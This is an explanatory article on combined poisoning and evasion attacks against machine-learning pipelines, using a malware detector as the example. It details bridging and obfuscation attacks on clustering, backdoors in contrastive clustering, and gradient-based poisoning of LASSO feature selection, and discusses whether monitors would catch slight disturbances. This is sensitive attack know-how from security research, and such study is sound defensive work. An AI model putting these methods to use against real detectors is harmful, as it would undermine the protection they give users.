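# Combined attacks on several components of a learning system

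## The pipeline, the attacker and the 2013 conjecture

A combined attack on a machine-learning system disturbs two or more of the system's components to reach one goal. A component is one step in processing data, such as sorting the data into groups, picking out the measurements worth keeping, or fitting the model that makes the decisions. When each step works on the output of the step before, the components form a pipeline. Spam filters, malware detectors and face-recognition systems are often pipelines, and there are people who gain from making each of them fail.

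An early statement of the idea appears in *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, a short conference paper from the University of Cagliari. Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013) suggested that an attacker might compromise the whole system by disturbing several components only slightly, which would make the attack hard to notice.

### A malware detector as a pipeline

Malware (malicious software) is a useful case because the people who write it also supply much of the data that detectors learn from. A security company might build a detector from files it finds on the internet. Some come from honeypots, machines deliberately left vulnerable to attract infections. Others come from VirusTotal, a service that accepts uploads from anyone and scans each file with more than 70 commercial antivirus engines. The company runs every file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what the program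 does.

The next steps follow Malheur, an open-source tool that Biggio, Rieck and colleagues attacked in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2014). Malheur turns the sandbox record into a vector, a list of numbers with one position for each short sequence of events. Each position holds 1 if its sequence occurred and 0 if not, and Malheur then rescales the vector to a Euclidean length of 1. In the simplest setting each sequence is a single event, so a program that produced four different events gets 1/2 in four positions and 0 everywhere else. The older of the two malware collections in the study had 3,131 samples and needed only 85 positions.

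Clustering sorts these vectors into groups of files that behave alike, without needing labels. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, write it as a function *f* that maps a dataset *D* to a result *C* = *f*(*D*). Behavioural clustering of malware assumes that a malware author can disguise a program's code in any number of variants, but that the variants will still behave similarly when run. Ideally, each group is one malware family.

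An analyst now examines a few files from each group and labels every file in the group as either harmless or a member of some malware family. This saves a lot of work, but one bad grouping can put the wrong label on hundreds of files that nobody has examined.

Feature selection uses the labelled vectors to choose a shorter list of positions, perhaps 20 of the 85, that best separate malicious files from harmless ones. Later steps use only these positions. The choice affects security as well as speed, yet Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, noted that few researchers had considered how a reduced feature set changes a classifier's resistance to attack.

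Training the classifier on the shortened vectors and their labels produces a scoring rule. The simplest rule is linear, *s*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight in *w*, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. A positive score means "malicious". Once the detector is in service, a new file goes through the sandbox, becomes a vector, loses the unselected features and receives a score. The company does not repeat the clustering for each new file, so an attacker who wants to influence the groups has to act while the system is learning.

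The chain is a composite. Malheur has no separate feature selection, and it classifies a new program by finding the nearest existing cluster. The advantage of the longer chain is that it contains all three components Roli and colleagues named in their suggestion: data clustering, feature selection and classifier training.

### Poisoning and evasion, integrity and availability

An attacker can reach this pipeline during training or during use. Poisoning means adding or altering training data. Evasion means altering an input during use so that the trained system misjudges it. The current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), also distinguishes between the training stage and the deployment stage. Older papers call attacks that influence learning "causative" and attacks that only exploit a trained system "exploratory".

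An attacker can poison the data of a company that collects files from public sources without breaking into its systems. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes an incident that researchers at the security firm McAfee investigated after an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a code-mutating tool to produce variants of a single file, and many samples of the family had reached a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. The variants shared between 74 and 98 percent of their code and had identical compile times. Some would not run but still counted as members of the family. The case shows that outsiders can add odd data to a shared collection, but it is weaker evidence of harm, because the entry identifies no detector that learned something false as a result.

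Attacks also differ in the kind of failure they aim for. An integrity attack lets chosen malicious cases through while the system otherwise works normally. An availability attack makes the system fail so often that its owner can no longer rely on it. In the malware pipeline, an attacker who wants only their own new trojan to pass mounts an integrity attack. A rival who wants the company to withdraw its detector would prefer an availability attack, where false alarms on harmless files work as well as missed malware.

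Clustering has no predefined malicious class, so it needs its own version of these definitions. Biggio and colleagues define an integrity attack as one that moves particular samples into a different group while leaving the other groups almost unchanged, and an availability attack as one that distorts the grouping as much as possible. They call the first "obfuscation" and only the second "poisoning", but both are poisoning in the wider sense because the attacker adds samples to the data being clustered.

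In *Trust Under Siege* (2026), Lan, Demetrio and colleagues poisoned Android malware detectors with two different aims. They hid small files that antivirus engines recognise as malware inside harmless apps, in a folder that common feature extractors ignore. About 20 engines on average then flagged the apps, so anyone who takes labels from those engines would label them as malware. In the availability attack, poisoning 1% of the training data with such apps reduced detector performance by 15% at settings that permit few false alarms. Making the detector flag one chosen harmless app while maintaining its general accuracy took 0.015% of the training data, or at most six files in a dataset of 40,000. The researchers call this an integrity attack, although it blocks a harmless program rather than admitting a harmful one, as integrity attacks usually do. NIST's definition, that the system produces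 the predictions the adversary wants, covers both cases.

An attack is combined only if the attacker sets out to disturb more than one component. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to the input she wants misjudged. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. But a backdoor can aim at the classifier alone, and then it is not a combined attack, even though the attacker acts at two moments. The same is true if she aims only to spoil the clustering, even if the classifier then learns from the wrong labels.

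### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

We can't usefully say whether someone could break a system until we specify the attacker. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017), whose framework appeared in a journal in 2014, describes an attacker by her goal, knowledge and capability, which lets a designer simulate her before the system goes into service.

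The goal is a quantity that the attacker tries to maximise or minimise. Roli and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that updates itself. For each user it stores a template, the average of five images. It admits anyone whose picture is similar enough to the template of the person they claim to be. If the similarity clears a second, usually stricter threshold, the new picture replaces the oldest of the five. The attacker wants to turn the victim's template into her own face, using as few fake pictures as possible, so that she can later be admitted as the victim without a disguise. She holds a sequence of printed faces up to the camera. Each picture accepted for updating shifts the template by one fifth of the difference between that picture and the one it replaces, so a series of small, individually acceptable steps can turn the victim's template into the attacker's. In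 the results for one attacker and one victim, her chance of getting in was already high after half of the submissions. The victim soon had trouble getting in himself, which she had not intended.

An attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained model's parameters and any answers the system returns to queries. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all of these, while one with limited knowledge must estimate what she lacks. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), an experiment first presented in 2013, compared the two on detectors that looked for malicious PDF files by counting keywords in a file's structure. One detector was a linear support vector machine, a common classifier that uses a weighted sum like the one above. An attacker with perfect knowledge could almost always get a malicious file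 past it by adding 5 to 10 keywords, each time choosing the one that most strongly suggested a legitimate file. The attacker with limited knowledge knew the features and the type of classifier but had never seen the trained model or its training data. She collected 100 files of her own, a fifth of the size of the original training set, labelled them with the real detector, trained a substitute on those labels and planned her changes against the substitute. She succeeded only slightly less often than the attacker with perfect knowledge.

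That result is a reason not to rely on secrecy, at least where an attacker can query the system. Evaluations often assume the attacker has perfect knowledge anyway, because this shows how badly the classifier can do in the worst case. NIST calls such attacks white-box. An attack by someone who has little beyond the ability to send queries is black-box, and one by the PDF attacker with her 100 files is gray-box, between the two.

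The attacker's capability is what she can change. Against Malheur, Biggio and colleagues assumed that she could submit new samples but could not alter anyone else's. They also let her add actions to a malware program but not remove any, since removing instructions might break it. A poisoning sample doesn't need to do harm, but a file that shows no malicious behaviour might never enter a malware collection. She may also calculate an ideal vector that no working program produces. Her attack budget consists of limits like these, including the number or share of data points she may control and how far she may change each one.

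Biggio and colleagues put the three parts into a single optimisation problem:

$$\max_{A'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\left[\,g(A';\theta)\,\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad A' \in \Omega(A)$$

Here *A* is the attacker's initial set of samples and *A′* is the set she submits. Ω(*A*) contains every version of *A* that her capability allows. Each θ is a possible description of the system, including its data and algorithm, and μ represents her beliefs about which description is true. The function *g* measures how well she meets her goal. If she has perfect knowledge, μ puts all its weight on the real system, so the average of *g* over possible systems is just its value for the real one.

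A combined attack fits the same formula, provided that θ describes every component the attacker means to disturb and *g* depends on the pipeline's final decisions. The problem is harder to solve because one submitted file may pass through clustering, feature selection and training in turn, and the version that best distorts the clusters need not be the one that best misleads the classifier.

### The conjecture

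Roli and colleagues argued that designers should anticipate attacks instead of waiting for them, and that attackers can target every design step, from data acquisition to the final processing of the classifier's output. In their closing section, they suggested that attackers might combine carefully made attacks on clustering, feature selection and classifier training. They wrote that such attacks could be harder to spot because they "may only slightly affect each of the system's components involved" yet greatly compromise the security of the whole system.

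The paper presents that as a conjecture and reports no experiment on it. Its only results are on face templates, where small changes accumulate over time inside a single component. They don't show whether small changes also accumulate across different components. *Pattern recognition systems under attack*, a longer article by the same three researchers (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014), widened the list of weak points to include parts that learn nothing, such as the code that parses a file before any analysis. It presented attacks on these parts as an alternative to attacking the learning algorithm.

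The conjecture contains three claims that an experiment could test separately. One is that the attack affects each component only slightly. Testing this requires a measure for each component and a standard for "slightly". For clustering, one can count the pairs of files that the attack separates or brings into the same group. For feature selection, one can count the features that enter or leave the chosen set, and for training, one can track the classifier's error on held-out files. The natural standard for "slightly" is how much each measure varies between batches of ordinary data.

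Another claim is that the system as a whole suffers badly. Testing this requires measuring end-to-end damage, which is the loss at the pipeline's final output, either overall or on the cases the attacker cares about. Measuring damage to earlier components is not enough. In the Malheur study, Biggio and colleagues warned that spoiled clusters may lower detection rates or cause more false alarms, but they measured the effect on the clusters and not on detection rates.

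The remaining claim is that the attack is therefore harder to spot. The fair comparison is with an attack on one component that does the same end-to-end damage. Even then, the conclusion needs an argument, because it depends on how the defender monitors the system. Small disturbances may slip past component monitors, which each raise an alarm when one component's statistic passes a threshold. A joint monitor, which raises an alarm based on the combined evidence from several components, might still catch them.

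It is also not obvious how the pipeline's output could go badly wrong while every component looks only slightly disturbed, because the classifier is one of the components and its decisions are the output. In an integrity attack, the attacker's own files are a tiny share of all files, so the classifier can accept them as harmless with hardly any change in its average error. An availability attack produces errors everywhere, and those are difficult to hide unless the test itself is faulty. This could happen in the malware pipeline if the company checks its classifier on files whose labels come from the same poisoned groups. The classifier and the labels would then be wrong together, and the measured error would stay low.

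## Attacks on clustering

Clustering is the first learning step in the malware pipeline, so an attacker who can submit files can reach it directly. Much of the early work attacked single-linkage clustering. Biggio and colleagues chose it because security researchers had often used it, for example to group malware and to find repackaged Android apps.

### How one point merges two groups

Single-linkage clustering starts with every data point in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups until only one remains. The distance between two groups is the distance between their closest members. The joins form a tree, called a dendrogram, which records the distance at which each join happened. To get the final clusters, the user cuts the tree at a chosen distance, the cut-off, which keeps only the joins made at or below it.

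Suppose six points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, and the cut-off is 2. Neighbours within each trio are 1 apart, so each trio forms a cluster. The closest members of the two clusters, at 2 and 5, are 3 apart, so the clusters stay separate. An attacker then adds a point at 3.5. This point is 1.5 from both the point at 2 and the point at 5, which is below the cut-off, so all seven points end up in one cluster, although none of the original points has moved.

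A wider gap needs more points. If the gap is *g* and the cut-off is *t*, then *m* evenly spaced points divide the gap into *m* + 1 steps of length *g*/(*m* + 1). The groups merge once each step is no longer than *t*, so the smallest sufficient number is

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{g}{t} \right\rceil - 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A gap of 3 with a cut-off of 2 needs one point, and a gap of 9 needs four. The sizes of the groups do not appear in the formula. If each group had 3,000 members and the gap were still 3, one point would still merge them, and it would be about one six-thousandth of the data.

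Bridging clusters takes more points in DBSCAN, another popular algorithm, because it links points only through "core" points, which have at least a minimum number of other points close by. If that minimum is ten, a lone point at 3.5 does not bridge the gap, and the attacker has to add more points around it. Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015), in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, studied this kind of attack on AnDarwin, a tool that finds plagiarised Android apps by clustering them. They call the planted apps "mines", and in their *Supplementary Material* they derive the number needed to bridge a gap from the distance threshold and the minimum number of neighbours.

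### Choosing where to build the bridge

Real data have many gaps, and the attacker has to decide which to close first. Biggio and colleagues define her goal by comparing the clustering with and without the attack. If *D* is the clean data, *C* its clustering and *A′* the set of points she adds, she solves

$$\max_{A'} \; d_c\big(C,\, f_D(D \cup A')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |A'| \le m$$

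Here *f*<sub>D</sub> means that the algorithm clusters everything but the comparison covers only the original samples. Her own points would otherwise distort the measure.

To calculate the distance *d*<sub>c</sub>, we write a clustering as a matrix *Y* with one row for each sample and one column for each cluster, and put a 1 wherever a sample belongs to a cluster. The product *YY*<sup>⊤</sup> then has a 1 for every pair of samples that share a cluster. The distance is

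$$d_c(Y, Y') = \lVert YY^\top - Y'Y'^\top \rVert_F$$

The Frobenius norm on the right squares every entry, adds up the squares and takes the square root. In the example on the line, the merger joins nine pairs of points that were in separate clusters. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so the distance is √18, or about 4.2. Under Biggio and colleagues' formula, *d*<sub>c</sub> is the square root of twice the number of changed pairs, although they describe it as the number itself.

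No formula predicts how the output of single-linkage clustering will change when a point is added, so the attacker needs a rule of thumb. When Biggio and colleagues tried one attack point in many positions, it did the most damage between clusters that were already close together. They therefore consider only *k* − 1 positions, the midpoints of the links broken by cutting the dendrogram into *k* clusters. The attacker adds a point at the most promising position, reclusters the data and repeats. Biggio and colleagues credit the underlying idea of bridging clusters to earlier work by Dutrisac and Skillicorn.

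Their three versions of the attack differ in how the attacker picks the candidate. In Bridge (Best), she tries each one, reruns the clustering and keeps the one that increases *d*<sub>c</sub> most. This takes *k* − 1 runs for every point she adds, which is slow on large datasets. In Bridge (Hard), she assumes that each candidate would merge the two clusters beside it and calculates the result without rerunning the clustering.

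Bridge (Soft) handles gaps that take several points to bridge. If two large clusters are 9 apart and the cut-off is 2, the first three points in the gap merge nothing. An attacker using Bridge (Best) would see no gain from the first point and would target smaller clusters that are closer together instead. Bridge (Soft) replaces the zeros and ones in *Y′* with probabilities based on how close each sample is to the members of each cluster. The estimated damage then changes smoothly, so the attacker can choose a point that helps merge the large clusters only after more points are added.

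### The 2013 experiments

Biggio and colleagues tested these attacks on three datasets, assuming an attacker with perfect knowledge. They averaged the results over five random samples of each dataset. The first was an artificial set of 80 points in two dimensions, arranged in banana shapes. The second had 475 malware samples, described by six statistics of their web traffic, such as the number of requests and the average length of the addresses. The third had 990 images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6, with 784 pixel values each.

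| Data | Clusters before | Attacker's share of the data | Clusters after | Split | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana shapes | 4 | 20% | 7 to 14 | 3.85 | 1.22 |
| Malware | about 9 | 5% | 20 to 25 | 2.76 | 1.12 |
| Digits | 3 | 1% | 100 (the maximum allowed) | 33.9 | 1.02 |

The last two columns are for Bridge (Soft). "Split" is the largest number of final clusters that contain members of any one original cluster, and "merge" is the largest number of original clusters with members in any one final cluster.

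Bridges increased the number of clusters because the defender in the experiment could cut the tree again after every added point, at whatever height gave the result closest to the clean clustering. No real defender could do this, because it requires knowing the clean clustering. Biggio and colleagues used this rule to find the least damage the attack would do.

In the example of points on the line, after the attacker adds a point at 3.5, the defender can lower the cut-off from 2 to 1.2. This restores both trios and leaves the attack point on its own, so there are three clusters instead of two. But if the attacker adds points at 3 and 4 instead, neighbouring points are all exactly 1 apart and no cut-off separates the trios. The defender can either keep all eight points together, which changes nine of the original pairs, or put each point in its own cluster, which changes six. Under the rule,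 the defender chooses the second option, which breaks up both trios completely.

The attack had a similar effect on the digits. The number of clusters reached its limit of 100 when the attacker controlled only 0.2% of the data, or about two images. The attack broke up the original groups but barely mixed them. Points placed at random did no damage to the digits or the malware, because each one formed a new cluster. A random image with 784 pixels is far from every real digit, whereas the first bridge images looked like the digits they were meant to connect. Biggio and colleagues concluded that having many features protects clustering against random points but makes it much more vulnerable to well-designed ones.

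### The attack on Malheur

In the attack on Malheur a year later, Biggio and colleagues gave the defender a more realistic cut-off. They split each malware collection randomly in half, chose the cut-off that best recovered the known malware families in one half, and attacked the clustering of the other. Over five repetitions, the average cut-off was 0.49 for the older collection, which ended in August 2009, and 0.63 for a newer one with 657 samples from five families prominent in 2013.

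The attacker could no longer use exact midpoints, because Malheur's features only record whether an event occurred and she could only add events. Instead, she copied the program at one end of a gap and added events from the program at the other end until the copy was about equally far from both. Suppose two programs have four events each and share three. Their vectors have length 1, so the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 3/4), or 0.71, which is above the older collection's cut-off. A copy of the first program with the second program's extra event added has five events and is 0.46 from each original, so it joins the two into one cluster.

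On the older collection, Bridge (Best) reduced about 40 clusters to 5 when the injected samples reached 2%, and to a single cluster at 5%. Each half of this collection had about 1,570 files, so 2% was roughly 30 files, or about one for every merger. Bridge (Soft) and Bridge (Hard) needed slightly more files, and random additions again achieved nothing. Another version chose bridges by how much they reduced the match between clusters and real malware families. It did about as well as the others, which suggests the attacker doesn't need to know the families.

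The attack did less damage to the newer collection, and at some point adding more files did no further damage. The candidate bridges were too far from the programs they were meant to connect, so they formed their own clusters. For example, two programs with one event each and nothing in common are 1.41 apart. The best possible bridge, a program with both events, is 0.77 from each, which is still above the merging threshold of 0.63. Adding one such file therefore merges nothing, and an attacker who chooses each file for its immediate effect has no reason to add it.

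Biggio and colleagues tentatively suggested that the newer programs gave the attacker fewer options because they had 78 different events, compared with 85 in the older collection. This difference is small, however. They also suggested that restricting the features might give defenders some protection, but left this for future work.

Even on the newer collection, the attack did large damage by the attacker's own measure, the distance *d*<sub>c</sub>, which reached 250 for 329 files. Under Biggio and colleagues' formula, this distance corresponds to about 31,000 changed pairs out of 54,000 possible, although they interpret it as 250 changed pairs.

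### Algorithms that are harder to bridge

Clusters are easy to bridge under single linkage because one close pair is enough to join two groups. Complete linkage uses the distance between the farthest members of the two groups. In the example on the line, the farthest members of the two trios are 7 apart, and a point at 3.5 does not change that. Average linkage uses the average distance between members of the two groups, and Ward's method joins the groups whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters.

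*Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro et al., 2024) compared these algorithms on images of the digits 0 and 4, using an attacker who altered existing images instead of adding new ones. It measured agreement with the clean clustering on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When the attacker made small changes to 1% of the images, agreement fell to 0.04 for single linkage but stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 for the other three methods. The attacker had planned those changes on a different algorithm, which may have made the three methods look more robust than they are. But a slower attack aimed directly at each of them still lowered agreement only to between 0.96 and 0.98.

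That advantage shrinks as the attacker's budget grows, so changing the linkage makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. With larger changes to 10% of the images, agreement dropped to 0.69 for all three. On a collection of newsgroup messages, altering 5% reduced average linkage to 0.77 and single linkage to 0.20. Villani and colleagues point out that Biggio and his co-workers extended their poisoning attack to complete linkage in 2014.

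For one algorithm there is a mathematical guarantee. Convex clustering gives each data point *x*<sub>i</sub> a representative *y*<sub>i</sub> and chooses the representatives that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lVert y_i - x_i \rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_{i<j} w_{ij} \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert$$

The first sum keeps each representative near its data point, and the second pulls the representatives towards one another. The weights *w*<sub>ij</sub> set how strongly each pair is pulled together, and γ sets the overall strength of the pull. Points belong to the same cluster if their representatives end up in exactly the same place.

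Zheng and Li (2025), in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, applied a known theorem about which values of γ recover a given grouping to data that an attacker has altered. If all the weights are 1, the theorem guarantees that the two trios on the line are recovered for any γ from 2/3 up to, but not including, 5/6. With γ at 0.75, the guarantee still holds if the attacker moves the point at 2 as far as 2.25. Beyond that, the grouping may survive but is no longer guaranteed. In their experiments, the clusters withstood moderate changes, after which the damage rose in steps. Their analysis covers moving existing points but not adding new ones, so it does not protect against the bridges described above.

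Image clustering may also be more robust when it uses a model that has learned from text as well as images. *VLM4Cluster* (2026) tested many image-clustering methods on 15 datasets with an evasion attack, making small changes to test images after the methods had been fitted. Six of the eight methods that used language matched or beat the best image-only result on at least two of three measures. But they did not consistently lose a smaller share of their performance than the image-only methods, so most of the benefit came from performing better before the attack.

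### Hiding samples in an existing cluster

Bridging is an availability attack. Obfuscation, the integrity attack on clustering, only moves the attacker's own samples. Biggio and colleagues write her preferred result as a target clustering *C*<sup>t</sup>, which agrees with the clean clustering on everybody else's samples. She then solves

$$\min_{A'} \; d_c\big(C^t,\, f(D \cup A')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert a_i - a'_i \rVert \le d_{\max} \text{ for every } i$$

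The constraint limits how far the attacker can change each sample. For each sample, she finds the nearest member of the target cluster and moves the sample straight towards it until it reaches that member or the limit.

Biggio and colleagues tested this on 330 images each of the digits 0, 1 and 6, plus 100 images of the digit 3 that the attacker wanted to hide among the 6s. The defender again chose the cut that best preserved the original four clusters. As the limit *d*<sub>max</sub> grew, the 3s first split into two or three groups. When it was between about 3 and 4, the 3s joined the 6s, and the 0s and 1s kept their own clusters. The largest possible distance between two such images is 28, and the altered digits still looked like 3s.

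The attack became less successful above a distance of 4. At smaller distances, some of the altered 3s had served as bridges for the rest. When the attacker moved them closer to the 6s, a gap opened behind them and some of the 3s separated again. Biggio and colleagues suggested that a smarter attacker might alter only a few samples to build the bridge, but they did not test this.

### Which of these attacks is slight?

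Anyone who looks at the output would notice 40 clusters turning into 5, or three digits turning into 100 fragments, so these attacks fail the conjecture's requirement that each component be disturbed only slightly. A single bridge only reduces 40 clusters to 39, and how noticeable that is depends on how much the count varies between ordinary batches. Yet that one merger could join a malware family to a group of harmless programs and cause later components to receive a wrong label. The number of clusters is therefore a poor measure of an attack's harm.

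Obfuscation is harder to detect. After the successful digit attack, the defender saw three tidy clusters, as if the 3s had never been submitted. The cluster of 6s did grow from 330 images to 430, which a check on cluster sizes might have caught, but an attacker hiding only five files would change the cluster's size much less.

An attack point that lies far from all the others can also give the attacker away, and a defender may discard it. Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, designed an attack that alters one sample without making it an outlier. This causes other, unaltered samples, called "spill-over" samples, to move to the wrong cluster. They proved that spill-over can happen with k-means, a common algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster average. Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial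 attack for poisoning clustering*, repeated the test on Ward's method and caused the same number of spill-over samples with a smaller change. So Ward's method, which resisted most of the damage in the *Sonic* experiments, can still misplace a few samples after one subtle alteration.

The least visible attack so far is a backdoor. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, attacked neural networks that learn to group images without labels. Training makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and teaches the network to treat them alike. A small patch pasted onto an image often survives in both copies, so the network can learn the patch as a cue for the image's cluster.

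On STL-10, a set of 13,000 images in ten categories, the researchers put patches on 5% of the training images. The poisoned model clustered 78.7% of clean images correctly, slightly more than the 74.8% of a model trained on clean data. Its accuracy fell to 9.3% when the test images had patches. The same patches lowered the clean model's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, so the damage came from what the poisoned model had learned. The attack had a smaller effect on ImageNet-10, another ten-category set, where poisoning 10% of the images left accuracy at 88.4% without patches and 73.3% with them. On a set of dog breeds, poisoning 10% of the images cut clean accuracy from 36.6% to 25.1%, a drop that a defender with some labelled images could notice.

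Zhou and colleagues gave each category its own patch during training and then tested images with the wrong category's patch. This required category labels, which the attacker in their threat model does not have. When they poisoned only one category of ImageNet-10, accuracy on patched images fell less, to 80.5%.

They also tried to repair the ImageNet-10 model by training it to imitate a clean one on a hand-checked tenth of the data. Accuracy with patches rose from 73.3% to 85.8%, while the clean model scored 89.0% on the same kind of test. The repair also requires the defender to have a clean model already, which they could simply use instead.

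## Attacks on feature selection

After clustering and labelling, the malware pipeline chooses which positions of each vector the classifier will use. An attacker who can get files into the training data can influence this choice. She might fill the selected set with features that are of little use for detecting malware, or remove the few that would identify her own programs.

In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) proposed a framework for attacks on feature selection and tested one kind on detectors of malicious PDF files. They attacked LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net, three popular methods that select features while fitting a linear score.

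### Selecting features with a penalty

All three methods fit *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b* to labels *y*, which are +1 for malicious files and −1 for harmless ones. They choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2}\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

The first part is half the average squared error on the training files. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets how much it counts. The methods differ only in the penalty:

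$$\Omega_{\text{LASSO}} = \sum_k \lvert w_k \rvert \qquad \Omega_{\text{ridge}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k w_k^2 \qquad \Omega_{\text{elastic net}} = \rho\sum_k \lvert w_k \rvert + \frac{1-\rho}{2}\sum_k w_k^2$$

LASSO penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and ridge regression penalizes half the sum of their squares. The elastic net mixes the two penalties in a proportion ρ between 0 and 1.

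Suppose there is only one feature, which is +1 if a program produced a certain event and −1 if it did not, and we leave out *b*. The feature matches the label in 162 of 300 files and differs from it in 138, so the average product of feature and label is 24/300, or 0.08. LASSO gets the weight by moving this average towards zero by λ, or sets the weight to zero if the average is within λ of zero. With λ at 0.1, the weight is zero and LASSO drops the feature. Ridge divides the average by 1 + λ, which gives a weight of 0.073. The elastic net with ρ at 0.5 applies both steps with half of λ, which gives 0.029.

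Ridge therefore rarely drops a feature by itself. To select *k* features with it, the designer keeps the *k* with the largest absolute weights.

Now an attacker adds seven files, 2.3% of the data, in which the feature matches the label. The average rises to 31/307, or 0.101, and LASSO selects the feature even though it predicts the label barely better than chance.

### How the attacker designs her files

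With many features, the attacker cannot work out the best files by hand. Xiao and colleagues let her choose the features of an attack file *x*<sub>c</sub>, whose label is fixed, to solve

$$\max_{x_c}\; W = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{2}\big(f(\hat{x}_j) - \hat{y}_j\big)^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

The sum covers the *m* clean files she has, either the real training set or a substitute she collected. *W* is the quantity the defender minimises, except that it leaves out her file. The defender's training does include that file, so *w* and *b* change whenever she changes *x*<sub>c</sub>. Most poisoning attacks have this form, with the defender's training problem nested inside the attacker's.

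To improve her file, she needs the gradient of *W*, which gives the direction in which *W* rises fastest:

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial x_c} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(\hat{x}_j) - \hat{y}_j\big)\left(\hat{x}_j^\top \frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c} + \frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c}\right) + \lambda\, r\,\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c}$$

Here *r* is the slope of the penalty. She can calculate everything in this formula directly except ∂*w*/∂*x*<sub>c</sub> and ∂*b*/∂*x*<sub>c</sub>, which describe how the trained model would change if she moved her file slightly. Retraining the model for every possible small move would be slow.

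She avoids this by using the optimality conditions, also called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. Training stops where no small change in *w* or *b* reduces the loss, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)\,x_i + \lambda\, r^\top = 0 \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big) = 0$$

These sums include her file. If she moves it slightly and the defender retrains, both expressions are zero again, so their derivatives with respect to *x*<sub>c</sub> must also be zero. Writing out those derivatives gives a set of linear equations in which the two missing quantities are the only unknowns. For ridge regression with one feature and no *b*, the solution is

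$$\frac{dw}{dx_c} = \frac{y_c - 2\,w\,x_c}{n\,(s + \lambda)}$$

where *s* is the average squared value of the feature. Each attack file has less influence when there are more training files or when λ is larger.

LASSO causes an extra difficulty because it sets many weights to zero, where its penalty has a corner and any slope from −1 to 1 is valid. The attacker can find the slopes, *r*, by solving the first optimality condition, which gives a single value and therefore a single direction to follow. The calculation is reliable only for small moves, since the equations change when a feature enters or leaves the selection.

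The full attack uses several files. The attacker trains the model on the clean data plus all her files, calculates the gradient for the first file and moves it in that direction. If a feature value leaves the permitted range, she moves it back to the limit. She shortens the step until it gives a sufficient gain in *W*, and then does the same for the next file. After the last file she returns to the first, and she stops when a whole round hardly changes *W*. (The published pseudocode accepts a step when *W* falls, which is the rule for minimising, although the attack maximises *W*.)

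By going through the files repeatedly, the attacker can adjust the early ones to suit the later ones. The bridging attacks on clustering lacked this flexibility, because the attacker never moved a bridge once she had placed it.

PDF features are keyword counts, which must be whole numbers, so the attacker can't follow the gradient exactly. Instead, she picks the features with the largest gradients, changes them one at a time and keeps the version with the highest *W*.

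### Measuring a change in the selected features

Counting the features that two selections share can be misleading, because even random selections overlap. Kuncheva's stability index corrects for this. If two sets each contain *k* of *d* features and share *r* of them, the index is

$$I = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

Two random sets share *k*²/*d* features on average. The index is the overlap minus this average, divided by the largest value that difference can take.

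Xiao and colleagues had 114 features and compared the 30 with the largest weights. Two randomly chosen sets of 30 would share about 7.9 features on average, which gives an index of 0. If two sets share 15 features, half of each set, the index is only (15 × 114 − 900)/(30 × 84), or 0.32. Identical sets have an index of 1. When they compared the top 50 features instead, the overlap expected by chance was about 22.

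### The experiment on PDF malware

The researchers collected 5,993 malicious PDF files and 5,951 harmless ones. They capped each keyword count at 20, so that one file with a very large count could not dominate the training, and then divided it by 20. They drew 300 files for training and 5,000 for testing, and repeated this five times. An attacker with perfect knowledge used the real training files to plan her attack, while one with limited knowledge used 300 other files from the same source.

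LASSO's error rose from about 2% without an attack to 20% when the attacker supplied 20% of the training data by adding 75 files to the original 300. Ridge and the elastic net did slightly better. Copying random training files and reversing their labels did much less damage. The attacker with limited knowledge did about as much damage as the one with perfect knowledge.

The selected features changed much sooner than that. With less than 5% poisoning (here, at most 15 files), LASSO's selection already differed from its selection on clean data almost as much as a random one would. The index also fell quickly for the elastic net, while ridge was more robust.

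A detector with a low index can still work, because several keywords may carry the same information and the classifier can then lose many of its features without failing. The 20% error is also hard to attribute to feature selection, because a single fit determined both the features and their weights. Training a new classifier on clean files, using only the features chosen under attack, would show how much of the damage came from the selection, but Xiao and colleagues did not report this comparison.

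An attack that makes feature selection almost random goes beyond the slight disturbance that Roli and colleagues had in mind. A defender who compared the new list of features with the previous one would see a big change. However, Xiao and colleagues note that feature selection is typically unstable even without an attacker, so some change is normal.

### Why LASSO suffered more than ridge

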